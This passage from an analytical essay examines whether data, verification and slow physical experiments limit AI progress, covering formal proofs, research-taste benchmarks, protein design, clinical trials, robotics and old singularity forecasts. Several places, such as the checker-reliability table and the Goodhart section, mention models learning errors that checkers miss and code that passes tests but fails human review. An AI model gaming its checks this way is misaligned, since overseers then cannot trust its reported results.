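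5. The improved model tries again, on harder problems once the easy ones have nothing left to teach it.

The third step adds the new information. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 3,000, and it can then learn from a solution far better than its usual work. If p is zero, however, more attempts won't help. Human text remains useful because it makes the model good enough to succeed sometimes.

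Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give the example of AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error.

The checker has to be more reliable as problems get harder. Suppose it passes every correct attempt but also passes a share f of the wrong ones. The share of passed attempts that are really correct is then

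p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Attempts that are correct | No wrong answers pass | 1 wrong answer in 10,000 passes | 1 in 100 passes | 1 in 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100% | 99.99% | 99% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |

A checker that accepts one wrong answer in 100 is fine for problems the model solves half the time. But on problems the model solves once in 10,000 tries, the same checker lets about 100 wrong answers into the training data for every correct one. Training can also raise the checker's error rate, because the model learns to make the kinds of errors the checker misses.

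Good problems and checkers are expensive. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and, by some guesses, use around 20% of their compute to generate data. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for these companies, says the work depends heavily on scarce human experts. He warns that if companies rush it, "you'll just produce slop."

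### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Formal mathematics is very close to the first column of the table. A mathematician can write a proof in the language of a program called Lean, which checks that each step follows logically from definitions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, made in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given point can differ from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as a library of about 17 million lines of code, with no explanatory paper. Alpöge says he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that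 Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Software checked the proof's 17 million lines, which nobody could have read in a day. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) ("The Riemann hypothesis reaches its finale! Lean officially certifies Claude's proof"), one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes and another in just over three. People also had to confirm that the proof was about the right statement, since Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. This was easy because specialists had already written the Riemann hypothesis into Lean's shared library and checked it many times.

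Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with Lean versions. The theorem concerns the permanent of a matrix, which adds up the same products as the determinant but without the minus signs. Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix, while the number needed for the determinant does not.

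These results refute the simplest version of the data argument, that a model trained on human text can only recombine what people already know, because neither proof was in the training data. They are weaker evidence about fields that lack an easy and nearly perfect way to check answers. People had also chosen both problems decades earlier, so Patel's inference from mathematics to AI research depends partly on whether AI can also judge which problems are worth solving.

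### Research judgement, where there is no answer key

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested part of that judgement in *TASTE* by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with confident judgements and scores at least two points apart. They estimated that human researchers would choose the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time.

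The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…* (2026) reports that in a November rerun, two of three newer models scored near chance and the third scored below it. Models got much better at mathematics and code over the same period.

The test is small, though. Random guessing on 92 pairs has a standard error of 5.2 percentage points, so even 60% is less than two standard errors above chance, and the differences between models mean very little. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to attribute to chance. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly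 each one answers it.

The labels are also opinions, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A model that judged a proposal better than the researchers did would lose marks for disagreeing with them. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that the models had too little time and no web search.

AI does much better when someone else sets the question and the results are scored. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate AI coded and ran. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert on each task with 2.3 times less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In Greenblatt's model, making a company's research compute go 2.3 times further would speed up its progress by about 1.45 times. The compute advantage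 had doubled every three months since December 2025. But when Sherburn measured final scores instead, the doubling time was 14.6 months, with no recent speed-up. Models may be getting faster at reaching good results without finding much better ones.

Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in political economy in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better research questions.

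The results in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fit this pattern less well. Models wrote proposals from the research literature as it stood in 2025, and these were compared with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Proposals scored well if they resembled what people did, so a good idea that nobody else had would score poorly.

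### The Goodhart Singularity

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this would happen to an AI improving itself in an isolated data centre. Its test scores would rise, but its abilities outside the laboratory wouldn't improve to match.

Tom Reed thinks models get good at the things they can practise, and that AI companies have nothing for them to practise on for most kinds of work. The internet contains plenty of advice on how to negotiate or raise money, but few step-by-step records of people doing it. He compares training on this advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Software is an exception because the code on the internet is the work itself.

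Reed argues that even if future AI needs less data, it can't learn a task if the relevant data doesn't exist. He doesn't think simulation can supply that data either, because an AI that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is accurate, and some facts, such as which product customers will prefer, don't exist until the customers choose. He concludes that superintelligence outside software will require using AI throughout the economy, which will be slow and expensive.

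The point about customers is the most convincing, because no amount of thought can reveal a preference that nobody has formed yet. The broader claim about scores is stronger than Goodhart's law implies. Suppose a company tries 1,000 training methods and keeps the one with the highest test score, and that scores and real ability follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.5. The chosen method's score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average and its real ability about 1.6, so half the apparent gain is real. Reed is right only if the correlation falls towards zero as the AI keeps optimising, which could happen if the AI writes its own tests for work it has never seen anyone do.

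Reed's best evidence is the gap METR reported between code that passes a benchmark's tests and code that project maintainers would accept. Companies have excellent data on software, so the gap may well be larger in other fields. But AI companies can observe AI research in their own offices, and Reed concedes that Anthropic benefits from using its own coding tools. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect delays in reaching superintelligence in medicine or business than in building a Superhuman AI Researcher.

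### Learning without forgetting

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, attributes the problem to how neural networks learn. Training adjusts a network's parameters to fit the examples it is given. If those examples cover only a new task, nothing protects the parameters that the old tasks needed, and the network often loses its earlier skills. Erden thinks an AI must be capable of continual learning, the ability to add new knowledge without destroying the old, to extend human knowledge and build on what it discovers.

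Developers can mix old examples into the new training, but Erden objects that the amount of rehearsal grows without limit. If a system learns one task a day and rehearses every earlier task each time, 1,000 tasks require 500,500 lessons. The objection is weaker if developers retrain the system in batches. Retraining on everything after each 100 tasks takes 100 + 200 + … + 1,000 = 5,500 lessons, which is 91 times fewer. However, the system then can't learn a discovery made just after one retraining until the next.

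In the meantime, a model can use new information in its context, the text it is working with. Erden doesn't count this as learning, because the model's parameters stay the same, but it can still achieve a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out by playing. According to R&D World, every leading system scored below 1% when the test came out. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model also learns more efficiently how to explore unfamiliar environments.

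The 2026 proofs are the clearest counterexample to the claim that AI needs continual learning to extend knowledge. A proof fits in a file, so later models can read it or train on it. Erden's objection is stronger for skills that are hard to write down, such as the feel for a laboratory or a company that people develop over years. A game of ARC-AGI-3 is far too short to test such skills.

### Learning from experience

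David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, agree with much of Reed's account of the problem. They think imitating people can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields. Human ratings don't solve this, because a model that learns from an expert's opinion of a plan can't discover a better plan that the expert fails to appreciate.

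Silver and Sutton want an AI's rewards to come from the consequences of its actions instead. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. People would still choose the goal, and their satisfaction would help correct the reward when it led to the wrong behavior. To show why consequences matter, Silver and Sutton imagine an AI trained on human thought from 300 years ago. It might reason about physics in Newton's terms, but without experiments it could not discover where Newton was wrong.

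They are much more optimistic than Reed because they expect no shortage of such signals once AI systems are acting in the world. Signals are plentiful, but some are very slow. One of their examples is a system that learns to reduce global warming from measured carbon dioxide levels. Those measurements would take years to show whether a policy had worked. A materials simulator could give results in minutes, but Szabo's doubt about learning from simulations applies to it.

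Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to test a stricter version of the idea. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, says that the company trains with no human data. If such a system became good at a task less well defined than a game, it would be strong evidence that human text is helpful but not necessary.

### Davidson's reply

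Despite the title of his article, Davidson thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is much less data on good research judgement than on code. But he denies that it would stop a software intelligence explosion that had already begun, or keep AI out of most other work for long afterwards.

Davidson's main point is that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either game. The transformer was designed for language but also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting and gathering, and people now use it for physics. Davidson therefore expects automated researchers to look for an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person needs, testing it on digital tasks and then on a few real-world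 ones. Once they found it, 1,000 people in each job could supply more than 300 years of experience by recording their work for four months.

This is a good answer to Reed's claim that an isolated AI couldn't tell good learning algorithms from bad ones, because the researchers could develop an algorithm on mathematics and then test it on accounting software it had never encountered. The answer is weaker where the data would have to come from people who don't want to share it, or where the outcome of a decision takes years to appear. Reed also told Transformer that the first round of recordings probably wouldn't work, and that problems like this could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

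Davidson accepts that the explosion itself would go more slowly. Much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data, which developers got by filtering human text and paying experts. If so, past estimates of r include gains from human data that would run out once AI passes the best human experts. New methods would also lack the millions of tutorials and programs from which today's models learned about the transformer.

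Davidson argues that such handicaps lengthen every round by about the same factor, so progress still accelerates. With r = 2, rounds of 12, 6 and 3 months would become 18, 9 and 4½ months if each took 50% longer. This holds only if the handicap stays constant. If it started at a factor of two and doubled every round, each round would take 24 months and progress would not accelerate. Davidson would be surprised if data more than doubled the length of the explosion, but he expects a constant handicap because of an argument, not a measurement.

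### Evidence that skills carry over

An AI company could test directly whether practice on mathematics and code, where answers can be checked, also makes a model better at choosing research proposals. It would give copies of one model different amounts of this practice, keep everything else the same, and see whether the copies with more practice chose better proposals. Comparing successive public models is much less informative, because companies change many other things at the same time.

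The proposals would need to be scored against something better than expert opinion. A funder could have experts and an AI choose separately from the same pool, fund both sets of projects, and a year later ask judges who didn't know who had chosen each project to rate the results. About 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from one that is guessing, so TASTE's 92 pairs are too few.

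If practice on checkable tasks carries over to ordinary software work, the share of AI-written code that passes its tests but fails human review should shrink without anyone training the model on those reviews. Companies could also count how many real examples a new model needs before it can do an unfamiliar job. If that number fell from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred within two or three model generations, Davidson's efficient learner would be close. Reed cites Mechanize, which sells practice environments, as describing an engineer who spends a week on each one to fix a single observed failure. If companies are still buying skills one at a time in 2028, practice on checkable tasks isn't carrying over very far.

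## Sensing and acting: how fast can machines learn from the physical world?

AI can practice mathematics and coding quickly because a computer can check each attempt immediately. In most of science and industry, someone first has to do something physical, such as make a part, move an object or take a drug. If limits on interaction with the world hold AI back anywhere, they should do so in these fields.

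Feedback times vary enormously. Quinn Dougherty notes that a software build can return error messages in milliseconds. Nanochat, a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2025, takes about four hours to train a simple chatbot from scratch on eight H100 chips. In 2016, Google had up to 14 robot arms practise picking up objects. The arms made 800,000 attempts in two months, or one every minute or two for each arm.

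Adaptyv Bio, a laboratory that tests proteins for customers, advertises binding results in about three weeks. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in 2021 that manufacturing a finished chip can take up to 26 weeks. Clinical trials take about seven years per drug, according to *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026).

| Trial | Approximate wait | Consecutive rounds in a year |
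|---|---|---|
| Compiling a program | 0.1 seconds | 315 million |
| A robot picking up an object | 90 seconds | 350,000 |
| Training a small language model | 4 hours | 2,200 |
| Testing whether a protein binds | 3 weeks | 17 |
| Manufacturing a chip | 26 weeks | 2 |
| Taking a drug through clinical trials | 7 years | one every 7 years |

The last column counts rounds that each depend on the result of the previous one. Spending more money can make a round larger but often can't shorten it.

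### Laboratories: faster design, the same wait

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes a good test of AI design against laboratory results. Claude designed binders, which are small proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule, as many drugs do. Specialists have historically needed weeks or months for each target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs and found working binders for 14 of 15 targets. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs bound, or 27%. The laboratories got no usable measurement for a sixteenth target because its molecules clumped together, which better binders wouldn't have prevented.

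Claude did this mostly by running specialist programs that protein designers already use. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) reports that Claude followed a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to run such a project. Horsman puts the computing at 12,500 hours of H100 time and guesses that the laboratory tests cost another $100,000 or more. He thinks the real advance is that people who aren't protein designers can now direct these programs in ordinary language.

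In November, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 design the shapes of binders itself, using reasoning and ordinary code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets. Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist program, reported 19%, as noted in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) ("OpenAI says GPT-6 can design protein structures independently; experimental success still trails specialist models"). The two rates are only loosely comparable because some targets are much harder than others. Specialist models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's designs and helped choose which ones to test.

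GPT-6 did much better at rewriting proteins that already worked. When it redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small relatives of antibodies, 70% of the 182 new sequences bound.

Once a laboratory can test enough designs in one round to make a success likely, a higher hit rate saves money but little time. If designs succeed or fail independently, a 95% chance of at least one success requires testing 26 designs at OpenAI's hit rate, 15 at RFdiffusion's and 10 at Claude's. A standard laboratory plate has 96 wells, so any of these numbers fits in a single round.

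Suppose a specialist takes six weeks to design binders for a target and the laboratory takes three weeks to test them. If an AI does the design in a day, the project shrinks from 63 days to 22, which is 2.9 times faster. Speeding up design further then saves little time. *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in September an internal Anthropic model made more than 30 biology programs about four times faster on average. Making the one-day design step four times faster would save 18 hours of the remaining 22 days. The faster programs would still be valuable to laboratories that can't afford the $10,000 of computing that Anthropic allowed for each target.

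Interpreting results has become faster too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, reports that Claude took minutes to analyse data from two kinds of instrument that chemists use to check a compound's identity and purity. But somebody still has to make the compound and put it in the instrument.

Simulated tests would remove the wait if biologists could trust them. On MotifBench, a purely computational benchmark, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. Laboratory tests have yet to confirm that advantage. OpenAI warned in an earlier post, *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value because better scores may not mean more useful proteins.

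Automated laboratories mostly help by making each round of experiments bigger. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed more than 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory over six rounds, or about 6,000 per round, and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. A human team would have struggled to plan that many experiments, and a model that gets 6,000 results at a time may need fewer rounds.

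But few kinds of experiments can be automated so far. James Zou, a Stanford biomedical data scientist, says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that automated laboratories can do "mostly some chemistry experiments" and that work with animals is much harder. He also says existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

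A survey of 637 British and American scientists suggests that the backlog of experiments is already growing. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (September 2026) reported that AI saved these scientists nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

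The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many heavy users of AI, and its answers are all self-reported. However, most of its authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, which have no obvious reason to exaggerate an obstacle to AI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, likewise treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

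A queue of untested hypotheses can grow without science slowing down. If a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test them all, and with AI it now thinks of twelve but can still test only ten, after a year it will have 24 untested hypotheses and the same output. It gains only if it can tell which ten of the twelve are most promising. The weak results on TASTE, where models had to choose the better of two research proposals, suggest that AI may not yet help much with that choice, although those proposals were about AI safety, not laboratory science.

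Scientists also spend some of the time they save checking the AI's output. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checks, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

Scientists also use AI mainly for reading and writing, which were never the slowest part of an experiment. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. More than half of the average scientist's messages were for these tasks. Of the scientists who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They may well be right, since reading and writing take up much of a scientist's week, but the speed-up will be modest until experiments get faster too.

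### Medicine: eighteen months of design and nine years of testing

Rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, is a good example of what AI can and can't yet speed up. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Its scientists reported in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2024 that this took about 18 months. The company had announced the molecule in early 2021.

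Testing has taken much longer. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3…* (September 2026), the company gave the drug to its first patient in Phase 3, the large final trial before applying for approval, on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if things go well, which would bring the whole project to ten or eleven years. If a far better AI had found the same molecule in an afternoon, patients would get the drug only about 18 months earlier.

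Part of the wait comes from what doctors have to measure. Suppose a drug preserves d millilitres of lung capacity a year, and patients' results vary with standard deviation σ. After T years, treated and untreated patients differ by dT on average. With N patients in each group, the standard error of that difference is σ√(2/N). To keep the result equally clear, the trial needs

N ∝ 1/(dT)²

Cutting the trial to half its length therefore takes four times as many patients. But a trial of a drug that works twice as well can give an equally clear result in half the time with no extra patients. So AI could shorten trials by finding drugs that work much better. Safety would still limit how short they could be, because a side effect that takes two years to appear won't show up in a six-month trial, however many patients are enrolled.

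Covid-19 vaccines are the strongest evidence that the seven-year wait can be shortened. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Governments paid for factories before the trials had results, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and the virus was so common that the trials quickly recorded enough infections. Testing still took more than 95% of those eleven months. Few diseases offer such favourable conditions, but money and political will clearly shortened the wait greatly.

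Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about clinical trial policy, argues that this matters more than extra intelligence. She cites Eroom's law ("Moore" backwards), the decades-long fall in the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research spending. Scientific tools improved enormously over those decades, so if knowledge were the main obstacle, new drugs should have become cheaper. She also describes the scientists who saved an infant, baby KJ, with a custom gene-editing therapy. They know how to treat the next child, but the cost of manufacturing, partly due to regulatory requirements, is an obstacle.

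She supports her case with China's rise in biotechnology, which she treats as a natural experiment in the value of faster trials. Chinese companies now account for more than half of big Western drug companies' licensing deals, up from none a decade ago. Faster trials are probably not the only cause, but such a large change in a decade is hard to attribute to a sudden advantage in intelligence.

Eroom's law is weaker evidence for Teslo's argument than it first appears. She notes that the decline seems to have eased in the past decade, partly because genetics has helped companies predict which drugs will work. A capable AI could also help with such predictions. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Each drug would still take about seven years, so the large benefit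 to patients would come only after that delay.

Trials also produce the best data on people, which Teslo calls ultimately irreplaceable. A slow trial therefore delays both the drug and whatever AI could have learned from the trial. She recalls that when she raised worries about regulation at a dinner, someone from an AI laboratory replied that AI would soon be hyperpersuasive, since it had already beaten professional debaters on some benchmarks. This reply seems weak, because winning a debate is much quicker than changing a country's drug laws and then running the trials under the new ones.

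### Moravec's paradox and the missing robot data

Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, observed in 1988 that it is fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by noting that animals' senses and movements have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. In his view, people find reasoning hard because it is new to them, and seeing easy because most of the work is unconscious.

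*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a person's behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, whether the person is typing or solving a puzzle, while the senses gather at least a billion. Text records a good part of the information in behaviour but almost none of the sensory input. The ratio of 100 million to one overstates the problem, since most of what the eyes take in is repetitive. But *Ultra Instinct* (2025), a post about robot learning, notes that nobody can yet compress the full sensory stream into a form that a model can use in real time.

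Robots also have far less data to learn from than language models do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or 12 trillion words. A person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need 95,000 years to read them all. In November 2025 the robotics startup Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of recordings of real objects being handled, one of the largest such collections. That is 31 years of recordings, so the reading would take about 3,000 times as long. The company was then adding 10,000 hours a week, and at that rate it would need 1,600 years to collect 95,000 years of recordings. This comparison is only a rough guide, because an hour of handling objects may teach more or less than an hour of reading.

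Simulation is the cheapest way to close the gap. It worked for the Figure robot that learned to walk from years of simulated practice, because engineers can model a rigid leg on a hard floor quite well. Cloth, cables and food are much harder to simulate.

A simulator can still help by catching mistakes before they damage hardware. Christian Keil took eight months to build his first racing drone. He set it on fire in July, crashed it into a neighbour's roof in August, and only then downloaded a flight simulator. In Keil (2026), *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, he says a superintelligent AI could surely have done better. It would have started with the simulator, but it would still have had to wait for the parts, which he ordered in January and received in February. He says current models can already design circuit boards and choose parts, but he thinks too much gets lost between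 the digital design and the physical object.

Robots can also learn from video. Meta trained its 2025 model V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then control robot arms to pick up objects and put them down in two laboratories it had no data from. This is strong evidence that watching video can replace a lot of physical practice, at least for simple movements. But a video of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard they gripped it, and more delicate jobs depend on that kind of information.

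Companies could also build a lot of robots. If 100,000 robots each worked 16 hours a day, they would record as many hours as our reader's 95,000 years in about 17 months. At $30,000 each, they would cost $3 billion, or 0.4% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. Finding 100,000 different and useful tasks for them would be harder, because a robot that folds the same shirt all day soon has little left to learn. Households and factories would also have to be willing to take robots that are still learning.

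Robots do improve with practice once they are in use. Physical Intelligence, another startup, reported in November 2025 that letting its robots learn from their own attempts more than doubled the rate at which they completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures.

Current robots also have poor reflexes, which more recordings may not fix. Carr (2026) explains in *TWIRL #23* that a general-purpose robot runs several models at different speeds, because it can take a while to decide to make a sandwich but has to dodge a baseball immediately. Carr says the fast layers that control reflexes barely exist yet. Models small enough to respond quickly know less than large ones.

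Robotics is therefore a weaker case for the interaction limit than medicine, where spending more cannot make a seven-year trial finish in one year. A robot learns within seconds whether it has dropped a cup. The shortage is in robots and varied tasks, which money can buy. If the amount of robot data doubled every year, closing a 3,000-fold gap would take about twelve years. If it doubled every six months, it would take about six. Better use of video could shorten either time considerably.

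### Decades of progress in years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expected powerful AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That is much faster than most sceptics expect, but much slower than a transformation within days. He listed limits on even a very intelligent system, including the speed of the outside world, missing data, and human laws and habits. He thought these limits would matter most at first, and that AI would gradually find ways around many of them.

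The clinical figures make Amodei's range look hard to achieve. At today's pace, five to ten years is enough time for only one full set of trials, while a century is enough for fourteen, each of which could build on the last. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if trials get much shorter or a great many discoveries can go through them at the same time. Amodei expects shorter trials, because much of their length comes from evaluating drugs that barely work. The formula for lung trials supports him, since it implies that a drug five times as effective could give an equally clear result in a fifth of the time. Safety would then be the main reason to wait.

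In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist and blogger Smith (2026) complains that discussions of AI safety nearly always focus on whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow down to prevent it. He doubts that the debate should centre on an explosion. Daily life in 2026 gives some support to the idea that AI can become more intelligent without having equally large effects on the world. AI has been settling famous mathematical problems, and most people use it, but they still commute to much the same jobs, and productivity growth has been good but not extraordinary.

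That is a good reason not to expect an economic transformation the month after a breakthrough. It is much less reassuring about harms that need no laboratory or factory, because an AI can attempt a cyberattack and find out whether it worked about as quickly as it can test a program. Dougherty observes that many people accept that AI could have huge effects on office work and cyberattacks, but can't picture how it would transform robotics or nanotechnology. Results take longer to get in those physical fields, which gives people a decent reason to see them differently.

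### Superintelligence or only its effects?

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often accept or reject together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Slow experiments are a strong reason to doubt the third claim but very little reason to doubt the first, because a Superhuman AI Researcher needs no proteins, patients or robots. It does need chips, but most of those for 2027 are already on order or in use.

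The second claim is harder to judge, because a superintelligence must beat the best experts at cognitive tasks, and some of these concern the physical world. Choosing which drug to test, for example, is a cognitive task, although running the test is not. If an AI could learn to choose well only from the results of its own choices, it would need 21 years to learn from three rounds of drug trials. It can almost certainly learn faster from the records of thousands of past trials, as human experts do, and from quicker experiments on cells, but how much faster is unknown.

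Slow feedback would therefore delay superintelligence more in some fields than in others. An AI could surpass every expert in mathematics, software and AI research without waiting for clinical trials, while still making ordinary mistakes about drugs or materials. Even if an AI did become better than every expert in medicine, proving it would take years of trial results.

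## Which forecasts have been right so far?

Scoring a forecast means comparing what somebody predicted, and by when, with what had happened by December 2026. Many well-known claims about the singularity have no date, and some don't say what would count as the event. Forecasters who gave both have mostly underestimated AI in software and mathematics, and have sometimes greatly overestimated technology that people have to build in the physical world.

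### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

| Forecast | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ operations per second | 2020s | Right |
| Kurzweil: a supercomputer reaches 10¹⁶ | 2010 | About a year late |
| Kurzweil: a personal computer reaches 10¹⁶ | 2020 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | On track or early |
| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Too vague to score |
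| Vinge: the singularity | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | 2045 | Open |

According to Kurzweil's 2024 figures, $1,000 buys about 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. That is five times what Moravec required, but a twentieth of what Kurzweil had expected by 2020. Kurzweil had expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, but it didn't. At 18 months per doubling, personal computers will reach his 2020 forecast around 2030, ten years late.

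Moravec and Kurzweil forecast computing prices correctly but made mistakes about AI. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 looks much better now, but he thought the software would come from scanning brains. Developers instead made progress by training models on human text, with budgets that grew far faster than chips improved.

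Kurzweil has also stated his forecast for 2029 in more than one way. One is that AI will pass the Turing test, and chatbots have already fooled judges in short versions of it. But *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025, not Dario Amodei's essay of the same name) quotes him as saying that by 2029 AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which would include physical work such as plumbing. In 2010 he graded his own past predictions as 86% accurate, but some independent graders gave much lower figures.

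Vinge's wording is also hard to grade. *How's that Singularity coming along?* quotes his 1993 claim that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years. No AI of 2023 was superhuman across most work, but a defender could say that the means existed and nobody had yet used them properly. Vinge knew that people could keep postponing the date in such claims. He mentioned Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, and he also gave a range of calendar dates, which does not end until 2030.

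### The input that biological anchors got wrong

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report is easier to grade because she published each input separately. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a 2025 report card by John Crox to compare her inputs with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, but she did not account for training runs getting longer. Her biggest mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual rate was about 200%.

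Altogether, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year in this period, and it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, it increased 140,000-fold instead of the 600-fold she expected. At her forecast rate, that increase would have taken more than nine years.

The low figure for algorithms came mainly from one paper on image recognition. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers can't aim at it directly as they can at a simple benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

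Crox put the newer data into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, and the forecast moved from the early 2040s to about 2030. The corrected growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034, though Astral Codex Ten credits them for the change. The rest came from a new estimate that AI could already do roughly 2.5% of AI research in late 2024, which is much harder to check than the growth rates.

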